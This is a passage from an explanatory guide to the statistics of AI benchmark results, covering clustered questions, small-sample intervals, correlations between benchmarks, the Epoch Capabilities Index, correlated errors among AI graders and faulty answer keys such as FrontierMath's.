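That result holds for a typical system. The middle 90% of individual correlations ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, and many of the systems shared a base model or other software. Qiu says that neither experiment shows that a ρ from one model can be used to plan the evaluation of another. A new frontier model may also be atypical because it is better. If it solves nearly everything in most groups but fails in one, its correlation could be quite different from its predecessors'. A borrowed value is a better starting point than zero, but the reader should use a range around it.

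### Two answers for the same benchmark

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 expert-written rules. Its main analysis covers 5,180 questions, or about 44 per rule. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.896, which means a model's results on questions from the same rule are very similar. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the 5,180 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

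The paper also contains a more direct estimate, which treats each rule's average score as one observation. The resulting intervals are about ±4.1 points, 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The design effect is the square of that ratio, roughly 10, which implies an effective sample size of about 500. De Silva and colleagues call the wider interval a "looser bound", but the difference is too large to ignore.

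The published figures are more consistent with 500. For a model that scores 75%, each answer has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. If 90% of that variance lay between rules, the model's accuracy would vary across rules with a standard deviation of about 41 points. The paper reports an average of 22 points. It also finds that the answers were all right or all wrong in only 7% of rule-model pairs, which would be surprising if answers to questions about the same rule nearly always agreed. The 0.896 probably measures the reliability of the rule averages rather than the correlation between individual answers.

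Both figures are far below 5,180, and that affects the ranking. If the top two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance 15% of the time in a test that treated every question as separate, and 51% of the time in a test that used rules as the unit. An appendix gives the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, a clear lead on a separate rating scale, but the intervals for that rating are too narrow because they came from resampling questions instead of rules.

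### Very small samples

The usual 95% interval for a score p on n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a nearly normal distribution. Miller recommends this method for large benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, which include many of the expensive, specialised tests now used on frontier models.

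The ordinary interval obviously fails when a model gets everything right. For AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The problem is milder for less extreme scores. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

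They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96 for 95%, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes out of 12, the interval is 76% to 100%. The other method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the updated distribution over success rates is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). For AISI's 12 runs, the central 95% of that distribution is 75% to 99.8%.

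In simulations of small samples with grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage. That comparison favoured the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model that it assumes. When they changed the data to break those assumptions, the Bayesian method generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

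A benchmark can have many tasks overall but few long ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists this as the current version. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest.

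Most of the other tasks add little information about a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, according to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. In a curve of this kind, an attempt's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task the model completes half the time and 0.02 for one it completes 98% of the time. The 50% point therefore depends mainly on a few long tasks.

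METR's intervals reflect this because it resamples groups of related tasks as well as single tasks and runs. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in its published horizons, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. When so few tasks are informative, the choice of curve also affects the estimate.

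A METR employee who replied to the post agreed that the collection could not measure Opus 4.6's horizon accurately. But he argued that differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and every model is tested on the same ones. This is a reasonable defence of the rankings, but the estimate in hours remains just as uncertain.

### Starting from a headline score

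Often a reader has only a percentage and a question count. They can then guess how the questions are grouped, choose a low and a high value of ρ, and use each resulting n_eff in place of n in the Wilson formula. Correlations measured on other benchmarks help in choosing the values of ρ.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Average group size | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | A template | 10 in the most concentrated samples | 0.74 |
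| DROP | A passage | 16 | About 0.5 |
| MGSM | One question, in different languages | 10 | 0.28 |
| DiagnosticIQ | A maintenance rule | 44 | About 0.2 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 3 | About 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | A software project | 42 | 0.04 |

The ρ values for GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench Verified come from Qiu. The others were calculated by setting the design effect equal to the square of the published ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors, assuming groups of equal size. DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but their ρ values differ by a factor of about five, so the type of group alone does not determine ρ.

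GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 19.3% on the SemiAnalysis benchmark GDPx, whose 206 tasks came from 14 partners, an average of about 15 each. Tasks from one partner probably share a field and a style, but they are not rewordings of one task, so a correlation between 0.04 and 0.3 seems reasonable.

| Assumption | Design effect | n_eff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | 1 | 206 | 14.5% to 25.2% |
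| ρ = 0.04 | 1.5 | 133 | 13.5% to 26.8% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 5.1 | 40 | 10.0% to 33.9% |

The reader should report the last two intervals along with the values of ρ used to calculate them. The intervals are approximate, especially with only 14 groups. They are also somewhat too wide where GDPx gives partial credit, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

These intervals should not be used to compare two models by checking whether they overlap. Both models faced the same tasks, so some of the luck in the selection cancels out. If r is the correlation between their scores across tasks, then the standard error of the difference is:

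√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 on GDPx by 2.9 points. Even if the tasks are unrelated to one another, the 95% margin on that lead is about ±5.2 points when r is 0.5. The lead would exceed its margin only if r were above about 0.85, and we can't tell from the published totals whether it is.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) used headline scores in this way to check a table of nine older models on the 14,042-question MMLU test. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance. Chandrahas argues that results for each question could only reduce the number of such gaps, because comparing models on shared questions is more precise. But this assumes the questions are unrelated. If they come in related groups, the true margins of error are larger, and more of the gaps could be due to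 chance.

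## Work out how many separate things a set of benchmarks measures

An additional benchmark can make the estimate of an ability that earlier benchmarks already covered more precise, or it can measure a new ability and so show how broad the model's skills are.

To tell which of these a benchmark adds, a reader has to distinguish the error correlation, ρ, from the score correlation, r, which is how similarly two benchmarks rank models. Two maths tests by different authors, run in different harnesses, might have an r of 0.95 and a ρ near 0. The second test is then a real check on the first, but it doesn't measure whether the model can write software. A maths test and an essay test might have a low r but a high ρ if one biased AI judge grades both. They cover two abilities, but the judge's bias affects both scores.

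The target quantity determines what counts as an error. Suppose that a model's coding skill typically differs from its general ability by 4 points, and that each coding benchmark adds an error of 3 points of its own. The average of five such benchmarks is then typically off by:

As a measure of coding skill: √(9/5) = 1.3 points
As a measure of general ability: √(16 + 9/5) = 4.2 points

An estimate of general ability from a single coding benchmark would be off by 5 points, so adding the other four barely helps. An estimate from five benchmarks in unrelated fields, each with the same two sources of error, would be off by only √(25/5), or 2.2 points. The five coding scores are therefore independent evidence about coding but strongly dependent evidence about general ability.

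### How closely benchmarks agree about models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (A longer Epoch AI page is inconsistent about which of the last two figures is which, but its summary matches the order given here.) The difference is small, so a benchmark's subject label is a poor guide to how much new information it adds.

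Some of these correlations may rest on as few as five shared models, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A wide range of model ages can also raise the correlations. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI contrasts this with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. A reader comparing two new frontier models should expect benchmarks to agree less than a correlation of 0.73 implies.

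The choice of models can even reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for openly available models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) had a correlation of about 0.5. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Bigger models do better on both tests, so a mixture of sizes produces a positive correlation that is weak evidence of how the scores relate among models of similar size.

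### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao also propose a single number for the breadth of a set of scores. Their method splits the differences between models into components that are unrelated to one another. If λᵢ is the share of the total variance that belongs to component i, the effective dimensionality is:

ED = 1 / Σλᵢ²

In terms of the variances σᵢ², this is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴. ED is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and K if K components have equal shares. Shares of 90% and 10% give 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

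It helps to work out what this means for k benchmarks whose scores have equal spread and the same correlation r in every pair. The squared variances of the components then add up to k + k(k − 1)r², and the variances themselves add up to k, so:

ED = k / [1 + (k − 1)r²]

This looks like the formula for the effective sample size, with r² in place of ρ. For 15 benchmarks with r = 0.73, ED is 1.8, and adding more benchmarks with that correlation would never raise it above 1.9. But if the errors of the 15 benchmarks are unrelated, n_eff is still 15, so the reader has 15 separate measurements of whatever the benchmarks have in common, but information on fewer than two dimensions of ability.

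| Scores analysed | ED | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard: 6 benchmark scores, 4,576 models | 1.7 | 76% |
| The same leaderboard: 43 part-scores, 188 models | 4.5 | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified: 500 tasks, 134 AI systems | 7.9 | 34% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard: 1,000 tasks, 109 models | 1.5 | 81% |
| BigCodeBench: 1,140 coding tasks, 153 models | 28.9 | 17% |

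The table does not show that SWE-bench Verified is broader than a suite of six benchmarks, because its figure comes from single tasks and the suite's 1.7 comes from six averages. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each task, and six averages can never give an ED above 6. The number of named categories also doesn't show how many separate things a benchmark measures. The Berkeley leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories but measures hardly more than one dimension.

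Sha and Zhao treat ED as an upper bound, because pass/fail data inflate it. Correcting for this roughly halves the SWE-bench figure, from 7.9 to about 4. Of BigCodeBench's 29 dimensions, only eight stood out from randomly shuffled data, and only two or three were stable when the models were split into halves. The preprint also contradicts itself in places. It later attributes 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified to the largest component, which would limit ED to at most 1/0.505², or 3.9. Different ways of preparing the data may explain this, since Sha and Zhao say that such choices can change ED by a factor of four. The 7.9 therefore shows little more than that SWE-bench Verified measures several separate things, and far fewer than 500.

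ED also depends on which models are compared. For the six leaderboard scores, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven groups of models, and BigCodeBench's fell from 29 to 7 when Sha and Zhao kept only 10 of the 153 models. On the leaderboard, ED was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 among fairly strong ones and 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that the best models differ in more ways because they come from developers with different training methods. If the same is true of commercial frontier models, which the leaderboard did not cover, another benchmark adds more breadth for those models than one would expect from the overall ED of 1.7.

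The clearest redundancy in the study is between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Their rank correlation was 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed the suite's ED by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, changed it by 0.30. Sha and Zhao conclude that only 28% of the six scores (1.7 out of 6) "carry independent information". This is right as a measure of the suite's breadth, but it understates how much the scores can confirm one another. MMLU-Pro has its own questions and answer key, so a good score on it makes it less likely that a high BBH score came from a fault in BBH. Sha and Zhao also note that two highly correlated tests may measure different abilities that current models happen to gain together, and a new model might be the first to have one without the other.

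### Why one component dominates

Google's release table for Gemini 3 showed the model leading on nineteen benchmarks. Such tables are common because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out. Its analysis of benchmarks created in 2023 or later found that one component explained about half of the total variance. All the benchmarks listed for this component had similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component amounts to doing well at everything.

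A second, much smaller component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer over many steps, and negative weights to video, images and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Other analyses also find one or two dominant components, though these explain different shares of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance in 10 benchmarks to a single factor, using 156 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation in blocks of scores with none missing. The results differ partly because the methods do. Epoch AI filled missing scores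 with values from the five most similar models, which may strengthen the common pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also warns that this kind of analysis doesn't separate out what is specific to each benchmark, so it may fit the chosen benchmarks too closely.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, but these abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers fund all of them. Past benchmark scores would look nearly the same under either explanation.

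There are past examples of both. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early large language models overtook specialised systems at many language tasks just by learning to predict text. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also reports weak evidence of specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general level predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

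The choice between the readings matters most for a model trained in a new way. Suppose a developer trains a model almost entirely on programming tasks that software can check, and reports excellent coding scores. If the deep reading is right, the model should also do better work in law and biology. If the contingent reading is right, coding and law scores were correlated in the past because developers invested in both. This developer did not, so the coding scores are little evidence of how well the model does legal work. GPT-6.2 Astra is a small example of how coding and general scores can separate even in a familiar kind of model, since its coding result was flat while it gained on a general index.

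Humans are an extreme case of test-takers trained differently. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, humans and many models show opposite patterns of strength across benchmarks, and no single index can reproduce both. The post uses four abilities instead of one, but it has scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so it needs extra assumptions to tell the abilities apart.

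Epoch AI suggests testing the two readings with a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for, to see whether scores on it still follow the general component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. A reader with a particular use in mind can run a smaller version of this test by checking one score in an area far from the developer's main effort. If that score is also high, it is safer to rely on the deep reading for this model.

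### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts scores on one scale

Two models often have few benchmarks in common, so their averages are not comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. If model A scores 50% on one benchmark and 10% on a second, the second is harder. Model B can then be compared with A even if B was tested only on the second. The first version, by Ho and colleagues, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives an index value for 264 models.

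Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability C should score, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

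| Capability (ECI) | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Benchmarks can differ just as much in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini on medium effort a score of 142 in an older edition of the index. At that setting, the model scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Both results are consistent with the same level of ability, so the 19% is not necessarily disappointing.

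A score near the top or bottom of a benchmark is an imprecise measure of capability, because the curve of score against capability is flat there. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implies 176, give or take 4. According to the post, its simple model works worst at the extremes. For a similar reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A new model may not have four such scores in its first days.

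A single number fits the data fairly well. The predictions of Ho and colleagues explained on average 81% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The unexplained variance includes the special strengths that a buyer may care about most, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index for mathematics or software alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model at 160 would, and less well elsewhere. A high general ECI is mostly a forecast of cyberattack skill, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

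The formula for the index's uncertainty intervals treats the errors in a model's scores as unrelated, so each new benchmark narrows the interval as if it were fully independent. If one developer ran all the benchmarks in one favourable harness, the interval is too narrow. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks.

Sources disagree about whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that ECI's straight line and the exponential curve of METR's time horizons show the same trend with a transformed axis, and that neither really measures capability. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters much less for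 predicting a benchmark score, because the formula converts the index back into percentages.

### What happens when a benchmark is listed twice

Listing a benchmark twice in an equally weighted average doubles its influence without adding information. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are common. For example, the Artificial Analysis index includes FrontierCode 2.0, so a reader who lists both counts FrontierCode 2.0 twice.

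*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measured how much this matters. It collected developers' own scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering 10.3% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs. Like the ECI, its method fits a curve to each benchmark and places all models on one scale. It then reduces the weight of benchmarks whose written descriptions are similar. Each benchmark's weight is 1 divided by its crowding, which is the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself. A benchmark unlike any other has a crowding of 1 and keeps its full weight, while five identical benchmarks that resemble no others each have a crowding of 5 and get a fifth of the full weight.

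To test the method, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. With the similarity weights, they moved an average of 0.63 places, although one model still moved 44.

The advantage disappeared when few models had scores on the copies. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had each copy, the average movement was 0.68 places with equal weights and 0.76 with similarity weights. This happened because a model with only the original score still got just a fifth of the weight, as if it had reported all five scores. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating crowding separately for each model, over the benchmarks it reports, which cut the movement to 0.15 places. Since developers report different benchmarks, anyone who combines launch scores by hand should also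 divide weight only among the scores each model has.

Some similar benchmarks are worth keeping. In a simulation by Lin and Lin, adding copies of benchmarks left the error in the estimated abilities unchanged, but adding new measurements of the same abilities reduced it. In their real data, going from ten well-known benchmarks to the full pool raised the average correlation with rankings on held-out benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84. Part of that gain may come from differences in test conditions. In a broader comparison, the gain shrank from 0.036 to 0.024 after they removed 38 benchmarks with conflicting settings, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

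Similarity weights made the ranking more stable, but its predictions were about as good with equal weights. The weights also do not measure shared error. On a separate set of older tests, Lin and Lin checked whether benchmarks with similar descriptions tended to miss their predicted scores together, and found an association of 0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.06. A benchmark's description gives its subject but does not show which questions, grader or harness it shares with others.

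### Predict the next score before looking at it

Because benchmark scores are so strongly correlated, a new score is often close to what the earlier ones implied. A reader can avoid counting the same good news repeatedly by writing down a prediction before seeing each score, then updating their view of the model based on the difference between the two.

Suppose that a new model's first scores put it at an ECI of 150, with a standard error of 1.5, and that an ARC-AGI result is due next. The formula predicts 72%. Near that point, one ECI point is worth 0.21 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 4.2 percentage points, so the uncertainty about the model's ability makes the prediction uncertain by 1.5 × 4.2 = 6.3 points. Suppose also that scores on this benchmark typically differ from the curve by 5 points, because of chance and because some models are unusually good or bad at such puzzles. The total uncertainty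 is:

√(6.3² + 5²) = 8.0 points

The model then scores 75%, only 3 points more than the earlier scores implied. The result could still be reported as an enormous leap, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, would be expected to score about 4%.

The reader should not attribute even the whole of that difference to general ability. The share that belongs there is 6.3²/(6.3² + 5²), or 61%. Dividing by 4.2 turns it into ECI points:

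Change in ECI = 0.61 × (actual score − predicted score) / 4.2

| ARC-AGI score | Difference from prediction | New ECI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −12 points | 148.3 |
| 72% | 0 | 150.0 |
| 75% | +3 points | 150.4 |
| 85% | +13 points | 151.9 |

The standard error falls from 1.5 to about 0.9 in every row, so even a score that exactly matches the prediction makes the estimate more certain without changing it.

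That gain in certainty depends on the scores having independent errors. Suppose all the scores come from one harness that could raise or lower the model's apparent ability by about 2 ECI points. The real standard error then falls only from √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 to √(0.9² + 2²) = 2.2, and more scores from that harness can never bring it below 2. Checking predictions against new scores would not reveal the problem, because a harness that inflates the early scores inflates both the prediction and the next score.

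The 5-point allowance should be larger for a less ordinary model. For a model trained in a new way, a reader who leans towards the contingent reading might use 12 points. The share attributed to general ability then drops to 22%, and a score of 60% lowers the estimate by 0.6 ECI points instead of 1.7. The test conditions also have to match. The ECI uses a model's best score at any effort setting, so a result at low effort should be below the prediction.

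Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how accurate such predictions are. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a tool, BenchPress, that predicts the missing ones. For 27 newly released models, they used only data from before each release plus five of the model's own scores. Half of the predictions were within 4.8 points of the actual score. A 5-point difference between the predicted and actual scores is therefore ordinary, and they note that changing the harness alone can move a score by more than that. They also warn that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails.

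Predictions of benchmark scores tend to be less accurate for new frontier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark result from a few of its questions, and all of them became much less accurate for models stronger than the models they were trained on. Predicting one benchmark from others is a different task, but it also relies on new models resembling old ones. Before trusting a prediction for a new frontier model, a reader can check how accurately the same method predicted the previous one's scores.

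A very large miss calls for a different response. In the example, a score of 40% on ARC-AGI would be 32 points below the prediction, or four times the expected uncertainty. The formula would lower the estimate to about 145, but the model may just be weak at visual puzzles, or the tester may have made a mistake. Lin and Lin's method limits the weight of such outliers for this reason. The most useful next result would come from someone else running similar puzzles in another harness. A second low score would point to a real weakness, while a score near the prediction would point to a fault in the first test.

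## Look for errors that would move every result the same way

A shared bias, b, adds the same amount to every result, on top of that result's own error eᵢ:

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

Comparing the results with one another doesn't reveal the shared error b, because it cancels when one result is subtracted from another. To find it, a reader has to examine how the testers produced the results and ask, for each thing the testers had in common, which way it would move a score and what test would expose it.

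### AI graders that make the same mistakes

An AI model that grades answers can accept wrong ones and reject right ones. Let p be the true share of right answers, ε₀ the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, and ε₁ the rate at which it rejects right ones. Then:

Reported score = p(1 − ε₁) + (1 − p)ε₀

With ε₀ = 20% and ε₁ = 5%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 65%. The same grader adds 15 points to a model that is right 20% of the time and takes 2.5 points from one that is right 90% of the time. Differences between models shrink by the factor 1 − ε₀ − ε₁, so a true lead of 10 points looks like 7.5.

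The usual remedy is to collect more ratings, and the cheapest way is to ask one model repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven fairly small open-weight models rate each answer ten times. On a set in which half the answers were right, the correlation between repeated ratings of an answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts. Ten ratings thus provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and at those correlations no number of repeated ratings would provide more than two independent ones would.

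Panels of different models do better, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had already given a label, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives:

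n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one pair in the whole set. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time.

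Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate task with definite right answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors.

A low n_eff is a warning that more judges won't remove a bias, but it doesn't measure the bias. That depends on whether the judges' shared mistakes tend to go in the same direction. If judges were wrongly lenient as often as wrongly harsh, the mistakes would largely cancel in the total score. Kohli's judges leaned toward "contradiction". It was the right label for 16.5% of the pairs, but wrongly choosing it accounted for about half of the mistakes on pairs that all nine judges missed.

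To expose a lenient or harsh grader, people can regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the AI's verdicts. That gives estimates of ε₀ and ε₁, and the formula above then yields the true share:

p = (reported score − ε₀) / (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

The sample has to include answers on which the AI graders agreed. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check 12,726 machine-generated labels for shop products. Experts reviewed all 1,416 labels that the panel's majority rejected and a sample of 400 that it accepted. From the sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimated that about 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong. Experts would have missed these errors if they had reviewed only the rejected labels. None of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample was wrong, so unanimity was stronger evidence of a correct verdict on this task than on Kohli's.

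### Whether different model families help

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels of judges on pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The table lists their panels alongside the others.

| Judges | Mean error correlation | n_eff |
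|---|---|---|
| One small model, ten ratings (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Seven models, three prompts each (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

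These studies seem to disagree about whether it helps to choose judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same developer (0.44) than between two from different developers (0.39). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, n_eff fell to 1.93. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, and part of the fall came from having seven judges instead of nine. At the original average correlation, seven judges would have an n_eff of 2.09.

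Hossain and colleagues found no sign that judges from the same family shared more errors on their main dataset, but on another dataset the correlation between judges' errors was 0.19 higher within families. Scarinci and colleagues found that three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. No single judge beat their full panel, but the panel's own votes had helped decide most of the labels it was scored against, which inflates its score.

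The design of Scarinci and colleagues' study explains most of the conflict. Their panel had one model from each family, so the 1.9-point gain came from using three models instead of rewording the prompt for one. They did not test two different models from the same developer. Together, the studies suggest that a different model gives a better second opinion than the same model asked again, and that it matters little whether that model comes from a different developer.

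A difference in capability between judges seems to matter more than a difference in developer. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Mixing the two kinds of judge raised n_eff to 3.8 but did not always improve the verdicts. The mixed panel did worse than the three frontier judges from different developers on one dataset (91.5% of pairs right, compared with 93.3%) and better on another (71.3%, compared with 68.0%).

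Averaging across models also doesn't remove a bias they all share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up. In the main experiment, every model overestimated on average, so averaging all 15 left the bias exactly as large as that of a typical model. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a panel of lenient judges.

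If frontier models from different companies graded two launch results, a sensible starting guess is that the correlation between the grading errors is 0.4 to 0.6. The correlation between the total errors will be lower if the two tests had different questions. A result that a program checked or people graded is a better comparison than a second model-graded result.

### Faulty answer keys and tests

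A mistake in an answer key causes right answers to be marked wrong. If the answers are exact mathematical objects, a wrong answer will hardly ever match a wrong key by chance, so the mistake lowers the score of every model that can solve the problem.

FrontierMath is the clearest recent case. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If all 19 had wrong recorded answers, a model that solved every problem in that tier correctly could have scored no more than 62%.

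Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. As with AISI's misconfigured router, the errors had little effect on comparisons between models, but they made AI look further from research mathematics than it was.

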